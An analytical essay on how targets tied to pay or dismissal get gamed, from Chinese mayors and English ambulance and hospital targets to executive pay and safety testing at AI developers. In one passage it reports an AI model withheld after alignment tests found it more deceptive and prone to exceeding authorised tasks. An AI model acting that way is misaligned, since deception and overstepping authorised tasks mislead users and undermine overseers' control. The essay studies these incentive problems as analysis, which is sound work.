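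On average, mayors underreported growth only slightly, giving 7.7 per 1,000 when the census implied 8.3. But they were competing with each other, so small differences in their reports could decide who won.

Suárez Serrato and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. If *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the strength of the government's audits, then

expected ability of the promoted mayor = *w* × ability if nobody could lie + (1 − *w*) × average ability.

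Suppose the average mayor scores 50 for ability, and promotion based on true figures would select someone who scores 70. If *w* is 0.25, the promoted mayor will score 55 on average. If audits are useless, *w* is zero and the promoted mayor will score 50 on average, the same as one chosen at random.

The formula applies when every mayor is lying, so lying gives none of them an advantage. In the invented company, by contrast, only a fifth of the managers lied, and they had a large advantage. Promotion based on figures that staff can manipulate may therefore select most strongly for dishonest people while gaming is still uncommon. The study has no measure of honesty apart from the figures, so it can't show whether this happened among the mayors.

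Mayors who missed their targets misreported less than the others. This fits the model, in which the weakest mayors lie least because they would have to exaggerate so much to win that an audit would probably expose them.

Audits changed how mayors behaved. In the year before a census or national fertility survey, the gap between the reported and census figures narrowed by about 0.3 per 1,000, mostly because actual births fell. What mayors reported changed little. If safety managers responded the same way, the prospect of an outside check would lead them to prevent more injuries, even if they still hid some.

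### Hospital chief executives

English hospitals offer a more direct test of dismissal for missing a target, because the government openly threatened it. From 2001 it rated each hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, on a scale of zero to three stars. A trust that failed a few key targets could get no stars, and its chief executive could then lose the job (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*).

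Twelve trusts received no stars in September 2001. Public Finance's *No-star trusts need more time* (2001) reported that the government gave six of their chief executives three months to respond, and gave the other six a year because they had been in post for less than 18 months. Eight of the 12 chief executives were still there the following February, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002), so a zero-star rating did not automatically lead to dismissal. By July the government had arranged for new management at six zero-star trusts, and five new chief executives had been appointed, according to a later answer in Hansard (2002).

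*The Governance of CEO Incentives in English NHS Hospital Trusts* covers 1998 to 2005 and finds a strong association between poor performance and the departure of chief executives. It finds little evidence that the best-performing trusts linked pay to performance, so the main risk to chief executives seems to have been losing their jobs. *Does public service performance affect top management turnover?* (Boyne, James and colleagues, 2010) covers 148 English local governments over four years and finds that senior managers were more likely to leave when services were worse. The effect was weaker for chief executives than for the teams below them, possibly because some chief executives kept their jobs by replacing members of those teams.

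These associations don't isolate the effect of targets, because boards also replace the heads of failing organisations when no national target exists. Measuring a target's added effect would require a comparison with similar organisations that had none.

Dismissals of chief executives are also hard to separate from resignations. The King's Fund's *The chief executive's tale* (2016) draws on interviews with hospital chief executives, several of whom left after critical reports by regulators. Some were under so much pressure that the job became unbearable. In the statistics, such a departure could look the same as a planned retirement.

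*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) looked at a wide range of measures and found little evidence that individual chief executives changed how English hospitals performed. If that is right, a hospital that dismisses its chief executive for missing a target can expect much the same results from the next one. But the study compares chief executives with each other, so it can't rule out that the threat of dismissal makes all of them try harder.

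## When targets backed by sanctions work: English health care

English health care in the 2000s offers the strongest evidence that targets backed by the threat of dismissal can do good, but also plenty of evidence of gaming.

By the mid-2000s, star ratings covered about 600 organisations in the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most health care in Britain. Each rating drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mainly for waiting times, counted most. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control, while those with none faced public humiliation. In 2004 the *Sun*, a tabloid newspaper, gave two pages to the heads of nine zero-star hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that nurses at one zero-star hospital wanted changing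 rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

Bevan and Hamblin argue that such systems work by damaging reputations. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin, in which Judith Hibbard and colleagues publicised some hospitals' rates of deaths and complications, sent other hospitals their results privately and gave a third group no report. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve, although patients didn't desert the ones with poor results.

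Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had much the same health policies as England until 1999, when the UK government gave them control of their own health services. They kept some targets but did not publish star ratings or tie the targets to penalties for managers. Researchers could therefore compare England with its neighbours.

### Two assumptions and four outcomes

The English regime became known as "targets and terror". Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared it with Soviet production targets and argued that it relied on two assumptions. The first is that the measured part of the work can represent the whole. The second is that gaming stays at a tolerable level, either because most people stay honest or because the measures are too complete and accurate for gaming to do much harm.

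Bevan and Hood describe "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't hide them either, and "reactive gamers", who share the government's goals but game the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity. Honest triers who see gamers earning stars may learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and start gaming too.

When a hospital reports that it has met a target, the government could be looking at any of four situations:

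- The hospital has met the target, and the rest of its work is as good as anyone could wish.
- It has met the target, but at the cost of unacceptably poor care in areas that nobody measures.
- Its figures look fine, but it has met the target in a way that defeats the purpose.
- It has missed the target and manipulated the data to hide this.

English hospitals provided examples of the last three. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients, and probably more, lost their sight over two years. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the time limit. Nine trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though in some cases junior staff were just following incorrect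 procedures.

These cases don't show how common gaming was. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, but nobody checked the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood called this an "audit hole" and wrote that a suspicious person might think the government preferred not to look. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

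In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they presumably did so in both years, so the rise suggests that some of the reported improvement was real.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

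English ambulance services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2000/01, before star ratings applied to ambulances, three of 32 services met the target. By 2004/05, 26 of 31 did, and the lowest rate was 68%.

Wales had set the same target for the same year. When its ambulance service missed it, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too. Scotland's service also reached less than 60% of these calls in time, and Northern Ireland's reached 51% in 2005/06. The Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services did, so money doesn't explain the difference between Wales and England.

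English ambulance services improved mainly where improvement affected their ratings. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and in every year from 2000/01 to 2004/05 only one service reached 75% of them within eight minutes. At the slowest service, the share fell from 35% to 27%. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

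The recorded times also showed that staff had altered some of them. If response times are recorded accurately, the number of responses should tail off unevenly after its peak, with no sudden change at eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, the NHS inspectorate, found signs in about a third of English services that staff had "corrected" slower times to eight minutes or less. At one service, the number of responses rose sharply at eight minutes and then fell sharply.

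To test for this, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of responses at each time between 7:01 and 8:00, and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. This is similar to Fisman and Wang's test of China's death ceilings. Where the break looked significant, the actual number usually fell outside the range that chance would explain. The method is better at detecting false times than at counting them, because calls that staff have moved into the eighth minute inflate the prediction for the ninth. Odd patterns can also have innocent causes, as at one service where the times spiked at every whole minute because staff rounded the ones they entered by hand.

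The inspectors estimated that corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore concluded that much of the gain was real. There is also evidence of how services achieved it. In Essex, for example, new managers improved staffing and bought vehicles.

The 6% covers only one kind of gaming. A service could also start the clock late, or downgrade a call after the ambulance had missed the limit, and neither would necessarily leave a spike at eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, too wide a spread to reflect real differences in how ill people were. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

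The practice continued after inspectors exposed it. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately, and that some had reclassified calls after the event. Control room staff in Wiltshire changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although inspectors had already identified their service as one of the worst offenders.

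It is also unclear how many lives the faster responses saved. The case for the target rested partly on a Scottish study of cardiac arrest patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes. Of these patients, 6% survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. The benefit grows with every minute saved, with no threshold at eight, yet staff commonly felt that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin wanted the government to also track how often ambulance crews restarted patients' hearts. Faster recorded times without more restarted hearts would be a reason to check how the service had achieved those times.

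### Waiting for an operation

In 2000 some patients in England were waiting more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and announced that the limit would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a 12-month guarantee without strong penalties.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in waiting times in Scotland from the change in England, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. By this measure, the English regime cut the share of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months by about 20%, the share who had waited over nine months by about 35%, and the share who had waited over a year by about 60%.

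The published waiting lists were a poor basis for this comparison, and Scotland's were more misleading than England's even though its penalties were weak. Scotland's official figures left out some patients, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose treatment was a low clinical priority. In December 2002 they left out 28% of the roughly 109,000 people waiting. They showed almost nobody waiting over a year, but Scotland would have missed its guarantee under English rules.

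Propper and colleagues therefore also used hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge performance. These recorded the whole wait from the decision to admit a patient to the admission. English hospitals could stop the official clock by "suspending" patients who were supposedly unfit or unavailable for treatment, but this did not shorten the wait in the discharge records. The discharge records gave similar results.

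A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the regime cut the average wait by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days. The researchers also looked for the damage that critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment relative to Scotland, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or length of stay. They found no clear sign that hospitals made urgent patients wait longer to make room for those near the limit.

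Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of around 1.7%. Deaths among emergency heart attack patients fell by 2.1 points, from an average of around 15.8%. A limit on waits for planned operations seems unlikely to have prevented heart attack deaths, so other things were probably improving in England at the same time. These could also account for some of the fall in waiting.

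Propper and colleagues compared hospitals within England, measuring the pressure on each by the share of its waiting patients who would pass the limit that quarter unless they were treated. A hospital under heavy pressure (the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (the 10th). It also removed about 180 more patients from its list and suspended about 70 more. Pressure from the target therefore seems to have led hospitals both to treat more patients and to take more off the list. The pressure had no detectable effect on death rates.

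Hospitals had legitimate reasons to remove patients from the waiting list, such as treatment elsewhere. Propper and colleagues suspect that the extra removals and suspensions either reflected better management of the list or were too few to affect overall results. But they could measure deaths only among people whom hospitals treated, so their figures would miss anyone who came off the list and never had the operation.

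NHS funding was also rising. The fall in long waits remained after the researchers allowed for spending or staffing, though in the first study it became smaller. Neither study can separate the effects of the targets and the penalties. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales. The main difference between the two after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. It too found that the English regime reduced waiting.

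Some research did find that hospitals diverted effort. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes work by Cookson in which waits fell at the expense of other aspects of quality, such as how many patients had to return to hospital. Much of that harm would not show up in death rates.

### Four hours in the emergency department

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an English emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The government required hospitals to keep it at or below 2% from the end of that year, and relaxed the limit to 5% in 2010. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts and found dramatic improvement between 2003 and 2006. They looked for neglect of unmeasured work and gaming of the measure, and found no evidence of any side effect critics had suggested.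 Ambulances did queue outside some hospitals, but a practice confined to a few places may not show up in national figures.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used data on 24.7 million emergency visits between 2011 and 2013 to study the target's effect on deaths. By then a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Managers of hospitals that kept missing the target were also likely to lose their jobs.

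The limit applied everywhere and no consistent records existed from before it, so the researchers had no unaffected hospitals for comparison. Instead, they used the distribution of departure times, which showed a huge number of patients leaving just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate when the patients in between would have left without the limit. For those patients, the limit cut the time in the department by 19 minutes, or 8%. Gruber and colleagues (2023) give a cut of 21 minutes in the published version.

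Patients who need longer stays tend to be sicker, and the target moved some of them into the group leaving before four hours, so simply comparing death rates before and after the four-hour mark would be misleading. The researchers adjusted for this. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who leave just before the limit would have left by then anyway and have a 2% risk of dying. The other 20 leave sooner because of the target and come from a group with a 4% risk. If speed makes no difference, the death rate among all 100 will be 2.4%. If the rate is only 2.1%, the target has cut it by 0.3 percentage points.

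With the real data, deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. After a year, the reduction was about 3%.

Doctors also changed their decisions to meet the limit, ordering slightly more tests and raising the share of patients admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in treatment or in time spent on the ward, which suggests that many were a way to meet the limit. They raised costs by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life saved cost about $43,000, around the upper end of what British health authorities consider good value.

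Gruber and colleagues give two reasons to think that hospitals did more than record false times. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, when a little more falsification would have spared them large fines. Admissions, costs and deaths also all changed sharply at four hours, which false times alone would not explain. The data on deaths came from national records that hospitals didn't control.

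The calculation still assumes that the hurried patients were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. If doctors hurried the healthier patients, or falsified only those patients' times, the death rate before the limit would look low even if no lives were saved. The researchers found no sign of this in patients' ages or in the share who came by ambulance, and only a tiny difference in the share who were women. But those three characteristics together explained only about 6% of the variation in who died, so doctors could have chosen patients by symptoms that the test didn't cover.

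Other evidence makes a real effect more likely. Deaths fell most among patients with the most serious diagnoses, whose waits had also fallen most. Deaths did not fall further where the limit caused more admissions. These patterns suggest that shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions, though the researchers acknowledge in their VoxEU column that these comparisons don't prove cause and effect.

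### Why the findings differ

Bevan and Hood looked for cases of gaming, while Propper, Gruber and their colleagues estimated average effects on patients. Both sets of findings can be true, because a target could reduce deaths across the country while a badly run eye department let 25 people go blind. A study of death rates would not detect the blindness.

The studies that found gains also had better outside checks. Hospitals could take people off an official waiting list, but they had little reason to falsify discharge records that nobody used to penalize them, and they couldn't change a national record of deaths. Ambulance services, however, supplied the response times by which the government judged them, and nobody routinely compared those times with how many patients survived. The ambulance gains are therefore less certain, though they may be just as real.

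Some targets also reward an act that is useful in itself. A hospital manager who cares only about the four-hour limit still has to get a doctor to the patient, and patients who see a doctor sooner often do better. Sending an ambulance quickly often helps patients too. A factory manager with an injury target, however, can meet it by leaving a broken finger out of the log, which does nothing for workers. Even in hospitals, only the patients whom the target counts benefit in this way.

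Finally, the easiest way to hit a target depends on how far a service is from meeting it. A control room worker can change a recorded response time from 8:20 to 7:59 in seconds. But a service that reaches only half its patients in time would have to alter a quarter of all its records to report 75%, and somebody would probably notice. To meet the target, it needs more ambulances at busy times. Many English services and hospitals started far from their targets, and extra funding made real improvement more affordable. Hospitals also knew years in advance that the limit on waiting for operations would keep tightening, so holding patients just below one year's limit would have made the next year's harder to meet.

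LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* (2014) draws a similar lesson from Gwyn Bevan's research. Targets with penalties can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, but they can make performance worse in areas such as policing. The summary lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Wiltshire. It also reports that Scotland later strengthened accountability for its targets and its performance then rose to match England's.

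## What AI developers reward now

AI developers mostly set their own safety targets, whereas the English government set hospitals' targets and published the results. Developers also disclose little about whether staff pay, promotion or dismissal depends on those targets. The clearest published example is a Microsoft bonus that depends partly on security, meaning protection against hackers. No developer seems to have disclosed a bonus that depends on how its models score in safety evaluations.

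### Microsoft's security priority

Microsoft disclosed two serious cyberattacks on its own systems in 2023 and early 2024, and a US government review board recommended changes. Charlie Bell, Microsoft's security chief at the time, responded in May 2024 with a long list of goals in *Security above all else*, and promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards them.

The company extended the idea to all its staff that August. A memo from Kathleen Hogan, then head of human resources, made security a "core priority" that every employee had to discuss with their manager in performance reviews. Managers would use their own judgement in taking security into account when they recommended rewards, and the memo set no company-wide numerical target for employees.

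Numbers matter more to the engineering teams. Many of Bell's goals are targets of 100%, such as protecting every user account with phishing-resistant login. Another goal is to fix severe flaws in cloud services faster. Microsoft scores teams' adherence to its security standards as "objectives and key results", a common system for setting and tracking goals at technology companies. Senior leaders review progress weekly and the board reviews it quarterly.

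Whether a team meets a target of 100% depends on which applications it counts. Suppose a team runs 1,000 applications, of which 900 meet the standard. It can reach 100% by repairing the other 100, shutting them down, or leaving them off the list. By May 2024 Microsoft had removed 730,000 applications that were obsolete or below standard, which improved security because hackers can't break into an application that no longer exists. Leaving applications off the list would produce the same percentage but keep them open to attack. Bell's goals include a complete inventory of software, which should make omissions easier to catch, provided somebody outside the team checks it.

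### How the directors score it

Listed American companies publish their top executives' pay in a proxy statement sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), financial results determined 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus for the year to June 2025. The other 30% depended on the directors' assessment of three things, including security. Each could score up to 200% of target.

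| Part of Nadella's bonus | Weight | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |

The payments follow from a target bonus of $7.5 million, three times Nadella's salary, and add up to the $9.555 million that he received.

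The directors' assessment decided half of the bonus for each of the other four executives in the proxy statement. If security made up a third of that assessment, it determined about 17% of the whole bonus. The proxy statement gives only each executive's combined score, which ranged from 140% to 157%.

Microsoft's independent directors scored Nadella, and the board's compensation committee scored the other executives. Possible indicators for security included faster responses to threats, less cybersecurity risk, customers' trust and a "security mindset culture". The directors also considered senior executives' views of Nadella's leadership and his own evaluation of the year.

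Microsoft published no formula for turning any of this into 140%. The directors cited "quantifiable progress" on Bell's goals but didn't give the quantities. They said Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers onto the security programme and had helped more than 700 rural hospitals with their cybersecurity. The first figure measures effort, and neither measures how hard Microsoft is to hack.

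This vagueness prevents an executive from stopping just short of an announced limit, as Chinese officials did with deaths. It also lets directors mark an executive down for neglecting something that no metric covers. But shareholders can't check the score, and the directors probably learn much of what they know about security from the executives they are judging. Microsoft's policy lets it recover pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but it would be hard to use against an executive who had merely presented a mediocre year well.

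The safety of AI models had no category of its own. The directors mentioned responsible AI under culture, where they credited Nadella with promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". That phrase covers both making AI safer and getting more people to use it, and the two can conflict.

### Security against growth

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is a reason to compare the reward for security with the rewards for everything else. Nadella's target stock award was $50 million. The number of shares he would receive depended on how fast revenue grew in four parts of the business, and the directors could then adjust that number according to how Microsoft's shares had performed against those of other large companies. Games revenue from the Xbox business had a 15% weight, worth $7.5 million of target pay, which was ten times the $750,000 tied to security.

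A small change in revenue growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, could also affect Nadella's pay more than a large change in his security score. Azure's revenue grew by 34.58% against a target of 36.76%, and this part of the award paid out at 85.52% of target. On that scale, one more percentage point of growth would have added about 6.6 points to the payout. Azure carried 35% of the weight, and each year's result counts for a third of three overlapping awards. If each award had a target value of $50 million, the extra percentage point would have been worth about $1.2 million to Nadella, before any change in the share price. Raising his security score from 100% to 140% was worth $300,000.

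Nadella still had reasons beyond his bonus to care about security. A bad enough breach could drive away customers, which would hurt revenue and the share price, and the board could dismiss him. A small bonus also gives executives little motive for gaming. But if an executive has to choose between shipping a feature now and spending a month securing it, the pay scheme alone probably favours shipping.

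Nadella's total pay fell about 6%, from $96.4 million to $90.6 million, in the year to June 2026, according to the October 2026 proxy statement, as reported in Constantin (2026), *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* puts his cash bonus at $10.3 million, higher than the year before, so any fall in total pay must have come from stock, although Constantin's article repeats a claim that weak Xbox revenue pulled down the bonus. Neither article gives the new security score or says whether the scheme changed.

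The company has also moved to tie pay more closely to individual performance. In November 2026 the head of Azure announced larger stock awards for the best performers and tougher conversations with staff who fall short, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. The article attributes the change to competition in AI and doesn't mention security. The change gives staff more reason to work on security if managers still treat it as a core priority when they pick the best performers, and less reason if managers mostly look at growth.

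Microsoft's shareholders have not been pressing for pay linked to safety. Three of the six shareholder proposals at the December 2025 meeting were about AI, but none concerned executive pay. The investor site AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists four proposals for the meeting on 8 December 2026, about climate, human rights, data operations in conflict zones, and whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. This evidence covers only Microsoft, so it doesn't show whether investors in other companies have asked for such pay.

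### Stock at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its executives' pay in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public that it filed on 26 October. The filing describes the company as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

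Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) breaks this down into $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in stock units, $4.03 million in stock options, and $4.01 million in other benefits, including $2.75 million for personal protection. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received the same salary, stock and options.

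The stock units turn into shares in quarterly instalments that began in February 2026, so an executive who leaves early loses the remaining units. They were also conditional on the registration statement for the listing taking effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the awards Anthropic made in 2026 combine a service condition with a "performance" condition that is also linked to the listing.

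None of these press accounts mentions a safety criterion, but safety may still have influenced pay. The accounts summarize a long document and could have left a criterion out, and a board can consider safety when deciding how much stock to grant without writing down a rule.

The listing condition could have given executives a reason to avoid bad news before the listing, including a bad safety result. But private companies often use such conditions because staff would otherwise owe tax on shares they couldn't yet sell. The condition may also have been met already. Negi (2026), writing for a company that sells investment services, says in *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* that the shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. If so, what executives receive now depends on their staying at the company and on the share price.

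The Amodeis' pay depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. At the end of 2025, each of them held 1,717,000 stock units that had not yet turned into shares. A $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.7 million to the value of those units, more than the $1.38 million annual salary each has received since July 2026. But the founders say they will give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. If they do, the same $1 rise is worth about $343,000 to each of them personally.

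Anthropic has tried to keep some of the people who oversee it free of this incentive. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. The trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee, according to a second Financial Express article also titled *Anthropic IPO* (2026). In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, flat pay suits such a job because good oversight is hard to measure. But the directors will receive $325,000 a year in stock and $100,000 in cash, starting with the 2027 annual meeting. The pay of those on the compensation committee, which oversees executive pay, will therefore depend partly on the share price.

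### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

There seems to be no public description of a scheme like Microsoft's at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies disclose the pay of a handful of executives at most and hardly ever publish how they rate engineers or choose whom to promote. A safety team at any of them could have numerical goals that affect its members' ratings without outsiders knowing.

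Most of the public information about pay at AI developers concerns stock. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, received $10.9 million in 2025 by the usual measure, and most of it paid for personal protection. By another measure, which includes changes in the value of shares he had not yet received, the figure was $213.9 million. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has promised Elon Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Neither condition depends on how safely xAI's models behave.

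Equity can reward safety indirectly. If investors expect a serious accident to bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, preventing one protects the share price, which benefits employees who must wait years for their stock. This incentive works best for harms that happen soon and can be traced to the company by investors. It works badly for a disaster that costs the public far more than the company is worth, because shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. It also does little to discourage harm that appears after employees have sold their stock.

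### Tests that can stop a release

A safety test can affect staff even if it isn't part of their pay scheme. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

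Suppose that an AI developer's 4,000 employees each hold $1 million in its stock, and that cancelling a release lowers the share price by 2%. Each employee loses $20,000, and together they lose $80 million. The researcher who reports the failed test shares that loss and also has to work with 3,999 colleagues who lost money. Some of them may have spent a year on the model and been counting on its release for a promotion. The pressure resembles that of Edison's group bonuses, with much more money at stake.

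Even without stock, salaries are high enough to make a career at a leading developer worth protecting. Fortune (2026), in an article about Anthropic, reports base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. An engineer with that much to lose might hesitate to hold up a release that executives want.

The Astra case is also evidence that people don't always give in to such pressure. Somebody at OpenAI produced an unwelcome result, it reached people with the power to act on it, and they cancelled the release. Network Rail's line managers, by contrast, often kept head office from learning of an injury. Testers may also have incentives to find problems, since a safety researcher who catches a dangerous model has done the job well and may earn a reputation for it.

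One cancelled release can't show how OpenAI treats models that come close to its standards. Fisman and Wang could detect manipulation because they had hundreds of results to compare with published ceilings. A developer releases only a few major models a year and may not publish the exact score that would stop one. If staff rerun a borderline test until the model passes, outsiders will see only the pass.

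### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for managing the risks of its models. The third version, from February 2026, introduced a public "roadmap" of safety goals in areas such as information security and model behaviour. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitions, not binding commitments, and says it will publicly grade its own progress towards them.

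These goals are targets in the same sense as in the factory injury log example, but Anthropic hasn't said that anyone's pay or job depends on meeting them. If none does, an individual engineer has less reason to falsify anything. The company still has a reputation to protect, as English hospitals did under the star ratings. It would also like to show that it met the targets it chose, like the authorities Goodhart described.

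A company that grades itself can also choose easier goals. If Anthropic sets ten goals that it is 90% sure of meeting, it should expect to meet nine, whereas with ten harder goals that each have an even chance, it should expect to meet five, though it might do more for safety. A good grade is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the goals were. Publishing the goals in advance helps because outsiders can judge their difficulty and notice if one changes or disappears.

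### What the European code says about incentives

The European Union comes closest to telling AI developers how to treat staff incentives. Developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, can voluntarily follow its code of practice to show that they comply with EU law. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

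Measure 8.3 of that chapter, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), concerns promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of one. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these include leaders setting the tone, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to. Another example is giving staff incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments of a model's risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that companies should let employees challenge decisions and regularly remind them of the policy that protects whistleblowers.

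Because these are examples, a developer could follow the measure without changing anyone's pay. The measure does not specify the size of a bonus or the metric it should depend on. A numerical target may also undermine part of the measure's aim. A bonus for a low rate of misbehaviour in tests would discourage risk-taking if staff earned it by making the model safer, but it would give the people who run the tests a reason to find less misbehaviour. For those testers, a flat salary and a manager outside the product team would fit the code's wording better than a bonus.

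## Would AI developers' safety metrics be distorted?

No AI developer seems to have disclosed a bonus tied to its models' safety scores, so there is no record of one going wrong. But the older cases suggest what would happen, through an argument with four premises:

1. Staff gain or lose by the number, or believe that they do.
2. The same staff influence how the number comes about.
3. The number can improve without the risk falling.
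4. The truth comes out late, or never.

If all four are true, some staff will probably improve the number instead of the model, and their managers will struggle to tell. All four were true of the first-aid cases at Edison. Where one is false, distortion should be rarer or easier to correct. English hospitals, for example, had good reason to want fewer recorded deaths, but they didn't control the national records, so researchers could trust the data.

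### Whether staff think the number counts

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a metric unrelated to safety. In early 2026 Amazon began ranking employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, so the count reflects how much work a person hands to AI. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Some staff raised their totals by giving unnecessary tasks to an internal tool called MeshClaw, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

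*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees the totals would not count in their performance reviews. Several worried that managers were watching anyway, and one told the Financial Times, "Managers are looking at it." Amazon had reportedly shut down the leaderboard by June, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard covering about 85,000 colleagues. In 30 days they used some 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. Gergely estimated in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, that these tokens would cost $900 million at list prices, and perhaps over $100 million after discounts. Engineers at Meta said the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. Meta removed the leaderboard after press coverage.

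An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely about asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it build features nobody wanted. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and cared less about reaching the top of the rankings than about not being seen near the bottom. Salesforce displayed a minimum expected spend, and developers there looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

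These were all usage metrics, not safety metrics. Many engineers who would waste money by padding a token count would presumably refuse to hide a model's dangerous behaviour, which could get people hurt. The accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous employees, so they can't show how common the padding was. But they show that a company can't remove an incentive just by announcing that a number doesn't count. If a developer starts ranking teams by their models' misbehaviour rates "for information only", some staff will probably assume that the rankings will affect their careers. An analyst quoted by SHRM, Jake Paul, expects measures of AI use to move quickly from informal leaderboards into formal performance reviews.

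Safety scores can also matter to staff even when no ranking or bonus depends on them, because a bad enough score can stop a release, as happened at OpenAI.

AI developers' safety metrics might be distorted less than metrics in other fields because safety staff are unusually committed. Many people who test AI models for danger took the job because the danger worries them, and a false score gives them nothing they want. They may also find new jobs more easily than bank tellers do, so the threat of dismissal should frighten them less. In Khan's experiment in Pakistan, health workers who had attended sessions about their job's purpose seemed willing to give up some bonus money to do unrewarded work. AI safety researchers might well do the same.

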